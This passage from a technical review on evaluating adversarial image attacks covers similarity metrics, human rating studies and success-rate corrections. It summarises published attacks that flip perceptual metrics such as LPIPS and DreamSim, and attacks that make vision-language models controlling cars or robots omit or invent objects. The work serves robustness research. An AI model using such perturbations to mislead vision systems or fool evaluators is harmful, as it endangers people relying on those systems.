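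Researchers could also use the labels to set a separate limit for each picture, an option that Sharif and colleagues raise. Addepalli and colleagues report that a picture's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given limit can change how people label it, so a pale bird against a bright sky might need a smaller limit than a black dog on snow. Sharif and colleagues point out that people might have to judge every picture if there is no reliable automatic way to set these limits.

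## Can a computed similarity score replace human judgement?

To set a separate limit for each picture, researchers need a quick way to tell when an attack has destroyed the content. Similarity scores are the obvious candidate because a program can compute them for thousands of pictures without asking anyone. Hameed and György, for example, discarded attacked pictures whose SSIM, one such score, fell below a cut-off. This works only if the score drops when people can no longer recognise the content and stays high when they can.

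### What each score compares

The oldest score in common use is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For a picture of n values on the 0–1 scale, it is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(√n / ‖r‖₂)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.04 gives a PSNR of about 28 decibels. PSNR depends only on the L2 norm of the perturbation and the size of the picture, so PSNR and the L2 norm always rank pictures of the same size in the same order.

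SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures one small window at a time. For a window of the original and the same window of the altered picture, it is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] × [(2c + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average values in the two windows, and σ² and σ′² are the variances, which measure how widely the values spread around the average. The covariance c is positive when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. The constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale, keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows. The first factor falls when the brightness changes, and the second falls when the pattern fades or changes. The program averages the score over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and a window in which bright and dark have swapped places scores below 0.

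Suppose a window has four values, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.55, which form a faint stripe. Two alterations each change every value by 0.05.

| Altered window | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 (brighter) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.995 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 (flat grey) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The norms are the same, but only the second alteration erases the stripe, and SSIM drops sharply for that one.

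Newer scores compare what a neural network computes from the two pictures:

- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects and compares its internal responses layer by layer. It weights the differences to match people's judgements of which of two altered pictures is closer to an original.
- DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also compares internal responses, but summarises them over the whole picture instead of matching them position by position. A slight shift, or one patch of grass in place of another, therefore costs little.
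- Image-embedding similarity uses a network that turns each picture into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A common source of embeddings is CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions.
- DreamSim joins the embeddings of three networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO), adjusts them to match human comparisons, and takes one minus the cosine.

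LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim are distances, so 0 means identical and larger values mean less alike.

### Fidelity, stealth and recognisability

People can judge an altered picture in three ways. Fidelity is whether it looks like the original. Stealth is whether it looks unaltered to someone who has never seen the original. Recognisability is whether people can still name its content, and an image is destroyed when they can't.

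| Altered picture | Looks like the original | Looks unaltered | Content can be named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fox photograph with every value moved by 1/255 | yes | yes | yes |
| A fox photograph under a bold checkerboard | no | no | yes |
| A handwritten 3 turned into its negative | no | probably | yes |
| A wide sky with its one small bird painted over | nearly | yes | no |
| A fox photograph reduced to static | no | no | no |

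The negative of the 3 has black strokes on a white background instead of white on black. Every background value has changed from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. SSIM is about 0.0001 in windows of plain background and close to −1 in windows that are half stroke and half background. Anyone can still read the 3, but the picture would fail any sensible SSIM cut-off.

SSIM can also stay high when the content is destroyed, as with the painted-over bird. If 3% of the windows touch the bird and SSIM drops to 0 in each, the picture's average is still 0.97. Tramèr and colleagues warned that an attacker can cover a small object with a small L2 change, and SSIM has the same weakness because it is averaged over windows.

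All the scores above compare the altered picture with the original, so they measure fidelity. They can stand in for recognisability only where the two agree, as they do for very small changes and for complete static. The scores are less reliable for pictures in between.

### How well the scores match people's ratings

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected the first public set of human ratings made specifically for adversarial images. They applied six attacks at five strengths to each of twelve ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered pictures. Eighteen people saw each one beside its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

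The attacks varied widely in strength. The budget for BIM went up to 3, which is no limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1. DeepFool's overshoot, the extra length added to the finished perturbation, ranged from the usual 2% to 500 times the perturbation's own length. Even so, DeepFool's changes were often undetectable, and its pictures account for most of an excess of ratings near 5.

In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues later built a much larger set of 10,586 images by running twelve attacks on 400 photographs. Fifteen of the sixty participants rated each picture. They first had five seconds to spot a difference from the original. If they saw one, they rated how annoying it was. If they didn't, they looked at maps of the difference, amplified 5 to 20 times, and the score depended on how much amplification they needed to see it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues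 call the result "stealthiness", but the raters always had the original in view, so it measures fidelity in the sense used here.

Both studies computed the rank correlation between each score and the average human rating. This correlation is 1 if the score ranks the pictures in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | Fezza and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
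|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| L0 norm (number of changed pixels) | 0.915 | 0.182 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.645 | 0.657 |

MAD ("most apparent distortion") uses different calculations for faint and for obvious changes.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible change and that quality scores should replace them. Their data support this for the L-infinity norm, which came last by a wide margin, but not for the L2 norm, which ranked the pictures better than SSIM and exactly as well as PSNR. L2 and PSNR tied because all the pictures in the study had the same size. PSNR scored higher than the L2 norm only on linear correlation after fitting a curve (0.962 against 0.914).

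The second study also shows how much such results depend on which attacks are included. The number of changed pixels predicted ratings well in the first study, where all six attacks follow gradients, but was almost useless in the second, probably because that study included attacks such as SimBA that make large changes to few pixels. MAD was the best predictor in the first study but not in the second.

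PSNR can also rank a pair of pictures the wrong way round. Liu and colleagues show one photograph altered by two attacks:

| Attack | PSNR | Human rating (0 to 1, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.04 | 28.35 | 0.33 |
| GUAP, which shifts pixels slightly | 27.36 | 0.58 |

PSNR is higher for the first picture, although people found its grainy noise more annoying. Shifting pixels can change many values along edges and in texture while the picture still looks natural. Across the whole collection, however, the researchers rate PSNR as the best of the existing scores, so this example is an exception to a fairly strong trend.

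Scores that learn from human ratings did better, but only after training on attacked pictures. One such score, AHIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.457 when used with its published settings and 0.972 after the researchers retrained it on them. Their own score, A2SM, reached 0.978. When trained instead on PIPAL, a collection of pictures from image-restoration programs and other sources of distortion, A2SM reached only 0.767 on attacked pictures. A high correlation on one collection therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on a new attack.

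Neither study asked people what the pictures showed. A viewer can rate the noise on a fox photograph "very annoying" and still see a fox, so even a perfect correlation with these ratings would not show the score at which viewers stop recognising the fox. High correlations are also easier to get when the distortions vary widely in strength, because nearly any measure can separate an invisible change from a ruined picture.

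Sharif and colleagues tested this more directly by asking participants to name the content of photographs. Among photographs altered by the same amount, as measured by the norm, participants were right far more often when SSIM was high than when it was low. SSIM therefore captures something about recognisability that the norm misses. But the researchers had deliberately made the two groups differ widely in SSIM, and people could still recognise many of the low-SSIM pictures.

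### Attacks on the scores themselves

A score built on a neural network can have the same weakness as the classifier under test. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with 12,227 sets of three pictures, each set containing an original and two distorted versions. In every set, all five human judges had agreed on which version was closer to the original. They then slightly altered the closer version and checked whether the score now ranked it as more distant than the other.

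The table covers a gradient attack limited to about 4/255 and an attack that changes a single pixel. The last two columns give the share of initially correct rankings that flipped.

| Score | Agreed with people before the attack | Flipped by gradient attack | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
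| LPIPS (VGG version) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often before the attack, but its rankings were among the easiest to overturn. DISTS resisted the gradient attack about as well as the plain L2 norm, but changing one pixel was enough to flip two-thirds of its correct rankings. After inspecting the altered pictures themselves, the researchers assumed that people would not change their minds about them, which seems reasonable for changes this small.

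One study tested whether pictures altered to fool one similarity score also fool others. It made 2,726 pictures that flipped rankings by the AlexNet version of LPIPS, with changes too small to see, then strengthened them with a second attack on the same score. At the strongest setting, these pictures also flipped 43% of the correct rankings by the VGG version of LPIPS, 33% by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by the L2 norm. An untargeted score is safer than a targeted one, but it isn't independent if the two are built in a similar way.

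DreamSim is more accurate than LPIPS but no more robust to attack. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked it on a similar task, in which people had chosen which of two variants was closer to a reference picture. The attack altered only the reference. The table gives the share of choices on which each score still agreed with people.

| L2 norm of the change | CLIP embeddings | DINO embeddings | DreamSim | LipSim |
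|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 29.9% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 8.4% | 59.0% | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.2% | 19.3% | 0.9% | 72.2% |

In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a change with a norm of 2.0, spread evenly, alters each value by about 1.3/255, which nobody would notice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so at that size the attacker controls DreamSim's output almost completely. DreamSim also did worse under attack than DINO, one of the three networks it combines.

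LipSim, the researchers' own score, learns to imitate DreamSim with a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. For a perturbation r and a fixed comparison picture z, this gives a guarantee:

|d(x + r, z) − d(x, z)| ≤ ‖r‖₂

where d is LipSim's distance. The price is about ten points of agreement on unaltered pictures. The guarantee is also of little use for destroyed images. A distance based on a cosine can never exceed 2, while fading a large photograph to grey takes an L2 norm of about 97, so the inequality permits any distance at all.

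In both studies the attacker made a nearly unchanged picture score as dissimilar to its original. An evaluator who relied on such a score would throw out readable adversarial examples and report too low a success rate. To get destroyed images accepted, an attacker would have to do the reverse and raise the similarity score of a visibly damaged picture.

Liu and colleagues tested whether A2SM can itself be fooled. They took pictures already altered by the fast gradient sign method and added a second, barely visible perturbation aimed at a perfect score. For pictures first altered at ε = 0.04, A2SM's value rose by 0.165 on average on its 0–1 scale, or nearly one grade of annoyance. The largest rise was 0.297. That isn't enough to give a ruined picture a perfect score, but the second perturbation took only a single step, and a stronger attack might raise the score further. They conclude that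 a learned score is suitable for judging finished pictures but should not guide the attack that makes them.

The same caution applies to simpler scores such as SSIM. If an attack searches for pictures with a high SSIM, all its results will have a high SSIM, so the score isn't evidence that the content survived.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models take a picture and a text and answer in text. They offer a more direct check than a similarity score, because a researcher can ask what the altered picture shows without needing the original. What the answer means depends on the model.

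Bartoldson and colleagues computed their attack on their own network, then used GPT-4 as a second check on whether the attacked pictures were still recognisable. GPT-4 recognised fewer of them than the human raters did. If the researchers had relied on GPT-4 alone, they would have called about 1,470 pictures invalid, twice as many as the 727 they counted with the human raters included.

GPT-4 judged these tiny pictures too strictly. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against human labels first.

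A researcher can also ask whether the label still fits, with a question such as "Does this picture show an arctic fox?" This is easier to score than a free description, but the question suggests the answer, and a model that tends to agree would say yes even to a picture of static. To measure that tendency, the researcher can ask the same question about pure static and about clear pictures of other things. If the model often answers yes to those, its yes answers on the attacked pictures are weak evidence. The wording can sway people too, so a yes-or-no question is also a weak test for them.

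The "semantic preservation rate" in *ADVEDM* (2025), a paper on attacks against vision-language models that control cars and robots, sounds like a measure of whether content survives. The calculation has three steps:

1. The attacked model describes the original picture and then the altered one.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, reads the two descriptions and lists the objects in each.
3. The rate is the share of objects in the first list that also appear in the second.

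Suppose the model describes a truck, a car, a traffic light, a road and a pedestrian before the attack, and a plate, a cat and a road after it. Only one of the five original objects, the road, remains, so the rate is 20%.

The experiment tested five vision-language models on 1,000 everyday photographs, with changes to the images of at most 8/255. An attack succeeded if it made the model leave a chosen object out of its description or add one that wasn't there.

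| Attack | Success rate | Semantic preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| MF-it | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| MF-ii | 85.2% | 11.3% |
| ADVEDM, removing an object | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| ADVEDM, adding an object | 70.2% | 71.6% |

These are averages over the five models. The first three attacks are earlier methods, and their highest rate on any single model was 22.5%.

The rate measures how much the attacked model repeats of its own earlier description, because only that model receives the altered picture and GPT-3.5-turbo receives only text. The low rates are therefore evidence that the earlier attacks thoroughly misled the model, not that they ruined more than four-fifths of the content. With changes of at most 8/255 on ordinary photographs, people could almost certainly still see the truck and the traffic light.

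The rate can also be wrong in the other direction. Borji's reversed attack makes a picture unrecognisable without changing the network's answer. A similar attack on a vision-language model could score 100% even if people saw only noise.

*ADVEDM* also reports that the rate for its own attacks drops markedly at budgets of 12/255 and above, and attributes this to damage to the other objects in the image. The measurement can't distinguish such damage from greater confusion in the model. Elsayed and colleagues changed photographs by up to 32/255 and thought that people with unlimited time could generally still see the original object.

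These limitations don't matter for the paper's own purpose, which is to test whether an attack changes one object in the model's description and leaves the rest alone. To measure what survives in the picture, a researcher could keep the formula but have people, or a model not used in the attack, describe both the original and the altered picture. The researcher would also need to apply the formula to two descriptions of the same unaltered picture as a baseline, because a model rarely lists exactly the same objects twice.

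Each check in this section depends on a different observer:

| Check | What examines the altered picture | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM | a formula | the values or local patterns are close to the original's |
| LPIPS, DISTS, DreamSim, embedding similarity | a neural network that also processes the original | the network responds to both pictures in a similar way |
| Label from an independent vision-language model | a model that the attack didn't target | that model can still name the content |
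| Semantic preservation rate | the attacked model | the attacked model still mentions the same objects |
| Human label | people | people can still name the content |

The second row becomes unreliable when the score and the target share a network. If an attack works by disturbing CLIP's embedding of a picture, CLIP similarity will be low even if the picture is still clear. DreamSim may have the same problem because it contains a version of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in classifiers, whose raw scores could lose nearly all trace of a photograph that was still plainly visible.

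### Testing the scores against human labels

The proof by Tramèr and colleagues means nobody can expect a score to be right about every picture. A score with a known and tolerable error rate could still be useful, and finding that rate requires experiments.

The experiment needs strongly altered pictures, some of them destroyed and many near the border between readable and destroyed, with labels from people who have not seen the originals. Slightly altered pictures would make any score look good. Overall agreement can also mislead when most pictures are valid. Of the 2,629 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had labelled, 1,902 were valid, so a score that accepted every picture would have agreed with the validity rule 72% of the time while catching no invalid ones. Researchers should instead report how many destroyed pictures a score accepts and how many readable ones it rejects.

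Researchers who replace human judgement with a similarity score should choose its cut-off on pictures from some attacks and test it on pictures from others, because the learned scores did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of distortion. The pictures should also include alterations such as negatives and painted-over objects, for which closeness to the original is a poor guide to whether the content is recognisable. The attack must not have used the score, or any network within it, to compute the perturbation or to choose which results to keep.

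A test could start with the altered pictures that Fezza and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have published with ratings. Researchers could ask new viewers to name what each picture shows, then check whether one score with one cut-off sorts the pictures much as the viewers did, including pictures from attacks that weren't used to choose the cut-off. If it does, they could use the score for the clear cases and ask people only about the close ones. If readable and destroyed pictures often have the same score, much as the two altered 3s that Hameed and György compared had nearly the same norms, people would have to label at least a sample of the pictures from every attack.

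## How to test recognisability with people and correct the success rate

Whether an attacked picture counts as recognisable depends on what researchers ask people about it, and a badly chosen question can make almost any picture pass.

### Why two labels are not enough

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 meaningless-looking fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had generated with an evolutionary algorithm. Each picture appeared with two labels, the network's own and one drawn at random from the other 47. Participants guessed which label the network had given and were right 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. For 45 of the 48 pictures, most people chose the network's label.

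If this had been a test of recognisability by majority vote, 45 of 48 meaningless patterns would have passed. One of them is a golden blob that the network labels "bagel". Its colour alone can lead people to choose "bagel" over "pinwheel", even if they don't see a bagel in it.

Offering more labels makes the test harder but doesn't solve the problem. In another version, Zhou and Firestone showed all 48 labels at once and asked "What is this?". For 81% of the pictures, people chose the network's label more often than chance. But chance is only 2.1% with 48 labels, so a picture could count towards the 81% even if nine in ten people chose a different label. Participants also couldn't answer that a picture showed nothing.

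They wanted to find out whether people can predict a network's answers, and the design works for that. They think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the pictures, and doubt that people could have named them without some idea of the possible labels. They compare the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog but that nobody thinks is one.

The same effect would make an attack that destroys photographs look more successful than it is. If an attack turns a picture of an arctic fox into pale static and a researcher asks, "Arctic fox or viaduct?", about half of those who guess will be right, and the pale colour may tip others towards the fox. In a sound test, people say what the picture shows in their own words or choose from the full list of classes, with a "cannot tell" option in both cases.

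People can easily choose from a full list of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but Zhou and Firestone considered a list of ImageNet's 1,000 labels impractical. Letting people answer in their own words avoids the list, but somebody has to match their answers to ImageNet's labels. That person shouldn't know which pictures an attack has altered, and should apply the same rule to all of them, so that if "dog" is accepted for an unaltered photograph of a terrier, it is also accepted for an attacked one.

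### What large studies have asked

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people whether pictures looked real or modified. They tested six attacks that have no limit on pixel change. Three alter colours, and three use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. The researchers picked 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this network labelled correctly, each showing a single ImageNet object.

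Each participant saw 50 pictures from only one attack, mixed with 50 unaltered photographs. They rated every picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
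| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

To count as imperceptible, an attack's pictures had to score within 0.2 points of the unaltered ones on average. Fazlija and colleagues checked this with an equivalence test, which assumes that the two groups differ and requires evidence that they don't. An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups are the same, so a study with too few raters can miss a difference. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and the smallest gap between attacked and unaltered pictures was 1.1 points.

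They conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how imperceptible its changes are. In their own figures, however, attacks with higher success rates tended to have lower average ratings (a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six attacks). Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if attacks on a robust network succeed mainly by changing pictures more.

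The ratings measure stealth, which matters to an attacker who has to avoid notice. They don't measure recognisability, so they don't show how many pictures the attacks destroyed. SCOOTER's definition of a successful attack requires people to give the altered picture its original label, but the study never asked participants for labels. This matters most for ACA, because SCOOTER describes ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

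Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, did ask people for labels. Their attack adjusts the settings of an image generator until a classifier misclassifies the generated picture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled 4,800 of these pictures from 12 classes (ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats). Three workers labelled each picture by choosing from a list.

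The majority vote matched the true label for 99.2% of the pictures. The match rate was 99.7% when the attack changed only fine detail and 98.7% when it changed the style, which can alter colours or add and remove objects. A few of the restyled pictures were unrecognisable. The vote didn't match the label for about 38 pictures, so leaving them out would lower the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. The attacked pictures were far from their starting images in every common norm, so a limit on pixel distance would have excluded many that people could easily label.

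The 99.2% comes from majority votes among three workers, and individual workers probably did worse. If each worker independently mislabelled 5% of the pictures, at least two of the three would be wrong on only 0.7%. Choosing among twelve very different classes is also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) alter the pictures in homework questions by up to 16/255 so that AI assistants tend to choose a particular wrong answer, which can give away students who copy it. To test whether the content had changed, three annotators compared 300 altered pictures with their originals side by side, without knowing which was which. Of the 900 judgements, 92.8% were "same", 5.2% "unsure" and 2.1% "different".

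Excluding "unsure" answers, annotators judged the content unchanged in 97.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 95.3% to 99.0%). The more cautious figure is 92.8%, which counts "unsure" answers as failures because doubt about whether two pictures show the same thing is a bad sign for the altered one. The average SSIM was 0.58, well below the 0.7 that Hameed and György required of CIFAR-10 photographs. A filter with a 0.7 cut-off would have rejected many pictures that the annotators accepted.

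The annotators could see the originals, which probably made the altered pictures easier to recognise. Someone who has just seen a picture of a fox can find its outline in an altered version that looks like noise to anyone else. Most of the attacks also failed, as the AI assistants still correctly answered an average of 90% to 96% of the questions they had answered correctly before, depending on the data set. The human judgements are therefore mostly about pictures that misled no assistant, but correcting the success rate requires judgements about the pictures that did mislead one.

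In a second, better-designed test by Braun and colleagues, five researchers with teaching experience each saw either the original or the altered version of a question, never both, and estimated how likely students were to choose each answer. They rated the planted wrong answer 2.75 percentage points more likely when the picture was altered. The 90% confidence interval was 1.6 to 3.9 points, within the 5-point margin the team had set beforehand. The team didn't ask anyone to name the content, but a recognisability test can use the same design.

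### Setting up the test

Each rater should see only one version of each picture, chosen at random. The attacked pictures should be a random sample of everything the attack produced, including its failures, because a researcher who picks the examples can pick the readable ones. The raters should also see unaltered pictures and a few of pure static, mixed in with the rest.

The unaltered pictures show how well people do without an attack, but people have to judge them in the same sessions as the attacked ones. In the SCOOTER study, unaltered photographs from the same collection scored about 1.0 on average when participants saw them alongside NCF's garish pictures, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's subtler ones. People judged the same kind of photograph differently depending on which other pictures they saw, so a baseline from another study is a poor substitute.

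Images of pure static show how often raters name an object that isn't there. Fazlija and colleagues began their study with a colour-vision test in which one picture contained no digit. Many people who said they had normal colour vision failed to choose "I don't see a digit", and the researchers suspect inattention. Raters may avoid "cannot tell" in the same way. If they often name an object in pure static, their labels for badly damaged photographs are also doubtful.

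Online raters need screening. Of the 128 people invited to the first SCOOTER experiment, 17 failed the colour-vision test, 16 failed a comprehension check and 5 failed attention checks hidden among the pictures, such as a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Another 16 left early, never started or had technical problems, which left 74. Researchers have to fix the screening rules in advance, and none should depend on the attacked pictures. Otherwise a team could remove raters whose answers it dislikes.

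The number of raters per picture matters as much as the total number of raters. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 from their first participants and found that 50 people give a stable average rating for an attack. But the NCF attack succeeded on about 2,735 photographs and received 3,050 ratings, roughly one per picture. A researcher can't tell from a single answer whether the picture is unreadable or the rater was careless.

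Having five people rate each of 1,000 attacked pictures takes 5,000 labels, or 100 each from 50 people. The researchers put the cost of a 50-person study at about £215, including payment for people who fail the checks. Adding unaltered copies and copies with random noise would triple the number of labels, and naming a picture may take longer than rating it, but the cost would still be modest.

Researchers also need to decide beforehand how to classify a picture from its five labels. They might call it recognisable if at least three raters give the original label, and changed to another class if at least three agree on a different one. The rest would count as destroyed. Bartoldson and colleagues were more lenient and accepted a picture if one confident rater gave the right label. Publishing the individual labels lets others apply a different rule.

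Raw agreement between raters can look better than it is. Suppose two raters each call 90% of the pictures recognisable, at random. They will still agree on 82%, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two raters agree on 90% of the pictures, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is moderate at best. Versions of kappa exist for more than two raters.

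Confidence intervals have to allow for the tendency of judgements of the same picture to agree. Braun and colleagues had more than 850 decisive judgements, but their interval is about as wide as 300 independent judgements would produce, which is sensible because they had 300 pictures. Fazlija and colleagues use a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between pictures.

### Three success rates from one experiment

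In an invented experiment, an attack alters 1,000 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. It changes the classifier's label on 950. Raters who haven't seen the originals give the original label to 430 of the altered pictures, including 400 of the 950 whose classifier label changed.

| | Classifier's label changed | Label unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still recognise the content | 400 | 30 | 430 |
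| People don't | 550 | 20 | 570 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The raw success rate is 950/1,000, or 95%. This is the right figure for an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence about the classifier, because the original label no longer clearly applies to 550 of the 950 pictures.

The rate over all pictures is 400/1,000, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 43% if the raters' verdicts are correct. It measures how often the attack makes the classifier misread a picture that people can read. It is also a minimum for the share of pictures on which the classifier can be fooled without loss of content. The true share may be much higher, because a gentler attack might have fooled the classifier on many of the 570 ruined pictures while leaving them readable. Hameed and György found such readable replacements for the digits that the elastic-net attack had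 ruined.

The classifier failed on 400 of the 430 recognisable pictures, or 93%. This rate measures how often it fails when the content has survived this attack, and here it suggests that the classifier is fragile.

The success rate among recognisable pictures is much less informative when few pictures stay recognisable. Suppose a second attack leaves only 10 of its 1,000 pictures recognisable and fools the classifier on 9 of them. Its rate is 90%, close to the first attack's 93%, but it produced only 9 valid adversarial examples, while the first produced 400. With only 10 pictures, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 60% to 98%.

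The pictures that stay recognisable aren't a random sample either. DeepFool and the noise attacks keep altering a picture until its label changes, so a picture usually stays recognisable because a small change was enough to fool the classifier. Suppose small changes fool a robust classifier on 5 of 1,000 pictures, and the other 995 become unrecognisable before their labels change. The raw success rate is 100%, and the rate among recognisable pictures is 5/5, also 100%. Only the share of all pictures that fool the classifier while staying recognisable, 0.5%, distinguishes this classifier from a fragile one.

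Some pictures may have been unreadable before the attack. If raters can name only 900 of the 1,000 originals, the other 100 can't be used to judge whether the attack destroyed the content. A researcher can leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator. If all 400 successes are among the remaining 900, the success rate rises from 40% to 44%.

### Random noise and other classifiers

The three rates don't show why the content was lost. To find out, researchers can add random noise to each original, with the same norm as the attack's perturbation for that picture, and show the noisy pictures to new raters and to the classifier.

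| | Attack | Noise, first possibility | Noise, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise the content | 430 | 440 | 900 |
| Classifier's label changed | 950 | 910 | 80 |

In the first case, noise of the same size has nearly the same effect as the attack, because the changes are so large that the arrangement the attack searched for hardly matters. In the second case, noise of the same size leaves most pictures readable and rarely fools the classifier, so the arrangement of the attack's changes both fools the classifier and hides the content. Gaziv and colleagues saw this second pattern in people when the perturbations came from a robust network.

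When matching the norm, researchers should measure it on the finished picture, because noise that goes beyond black or white gets cut off, which shrinks it. Two perturbations with the same L2 norm can also differ greatly in their largest change. A simple remedy is to shuffle the values of the attack's own perturbation to random positions, which leaves the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms unchanged before any values are cut off.

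Another check is to run the same attacked pictures through classifiers that the attack didn't use. Their outputs can be interpreted only alongside the human labels.

| People can name the content | Other classifiers get it right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the attack exploits a weakness of its target |
| yes | no | the classifiers share a weakness |
| no | yes | some trace survives that people can't use |
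| no | no | the attack has probably destroyed the content |

Without the human labels, the second and fourth rows look the same. Fazlija and colleagues tried their attacks on four more networks and found almost no correlation between how widely an attack's pictures fooled those networks and how realistic people thought the pictures looked. Their result concerns whether people notice changes rather than whether they can name the content, but it is a reason to be wary of using other networks in place of human raters.

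Poursaeed and colleagues used 800 pictures from their attack to test a classifier with a proven guarantee against small L2 changes. It was right on 63.1% of unaltered pictures but only 37.8% of those with altered detail and 21.7% of those with altered style. Workers could name nearly all pictures of these kinds, so the drop is mostly the classifier's failure. The drop doesn't contradict the guarantee, which never covered changes this large.

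### What to publish with a success rate

Researchers who report a success rate should state:

- the formula, with the counts above and below the line
- the attacker's goal, the pixel scale, the budget and the rule for stopping
- the norms of the finished perturbations, including the largest
- how they chose the pictures for the raters, and whether the sample includes failed attacks
- the exact question, the answer options, the viewing time and the size of the pictures on screen
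- how many raters they invited, excluded and kept, with the reasons for exclusion, the pay, and the raters' age and sex
- how many raters labelled each picture, how well they agreed, and the rule that turned their labels into a verdict
- the raters' results on unaltered pictures, on static and on noise of the same norm
- all four counts from the table of label changes and recognisable pictures, with the three rates and their confidence intervals
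- how many pictures changed class and how many became unreadable, as separate figures
- how other classifiers labelled the same pictures
- where to find the pictures and the individual human labels
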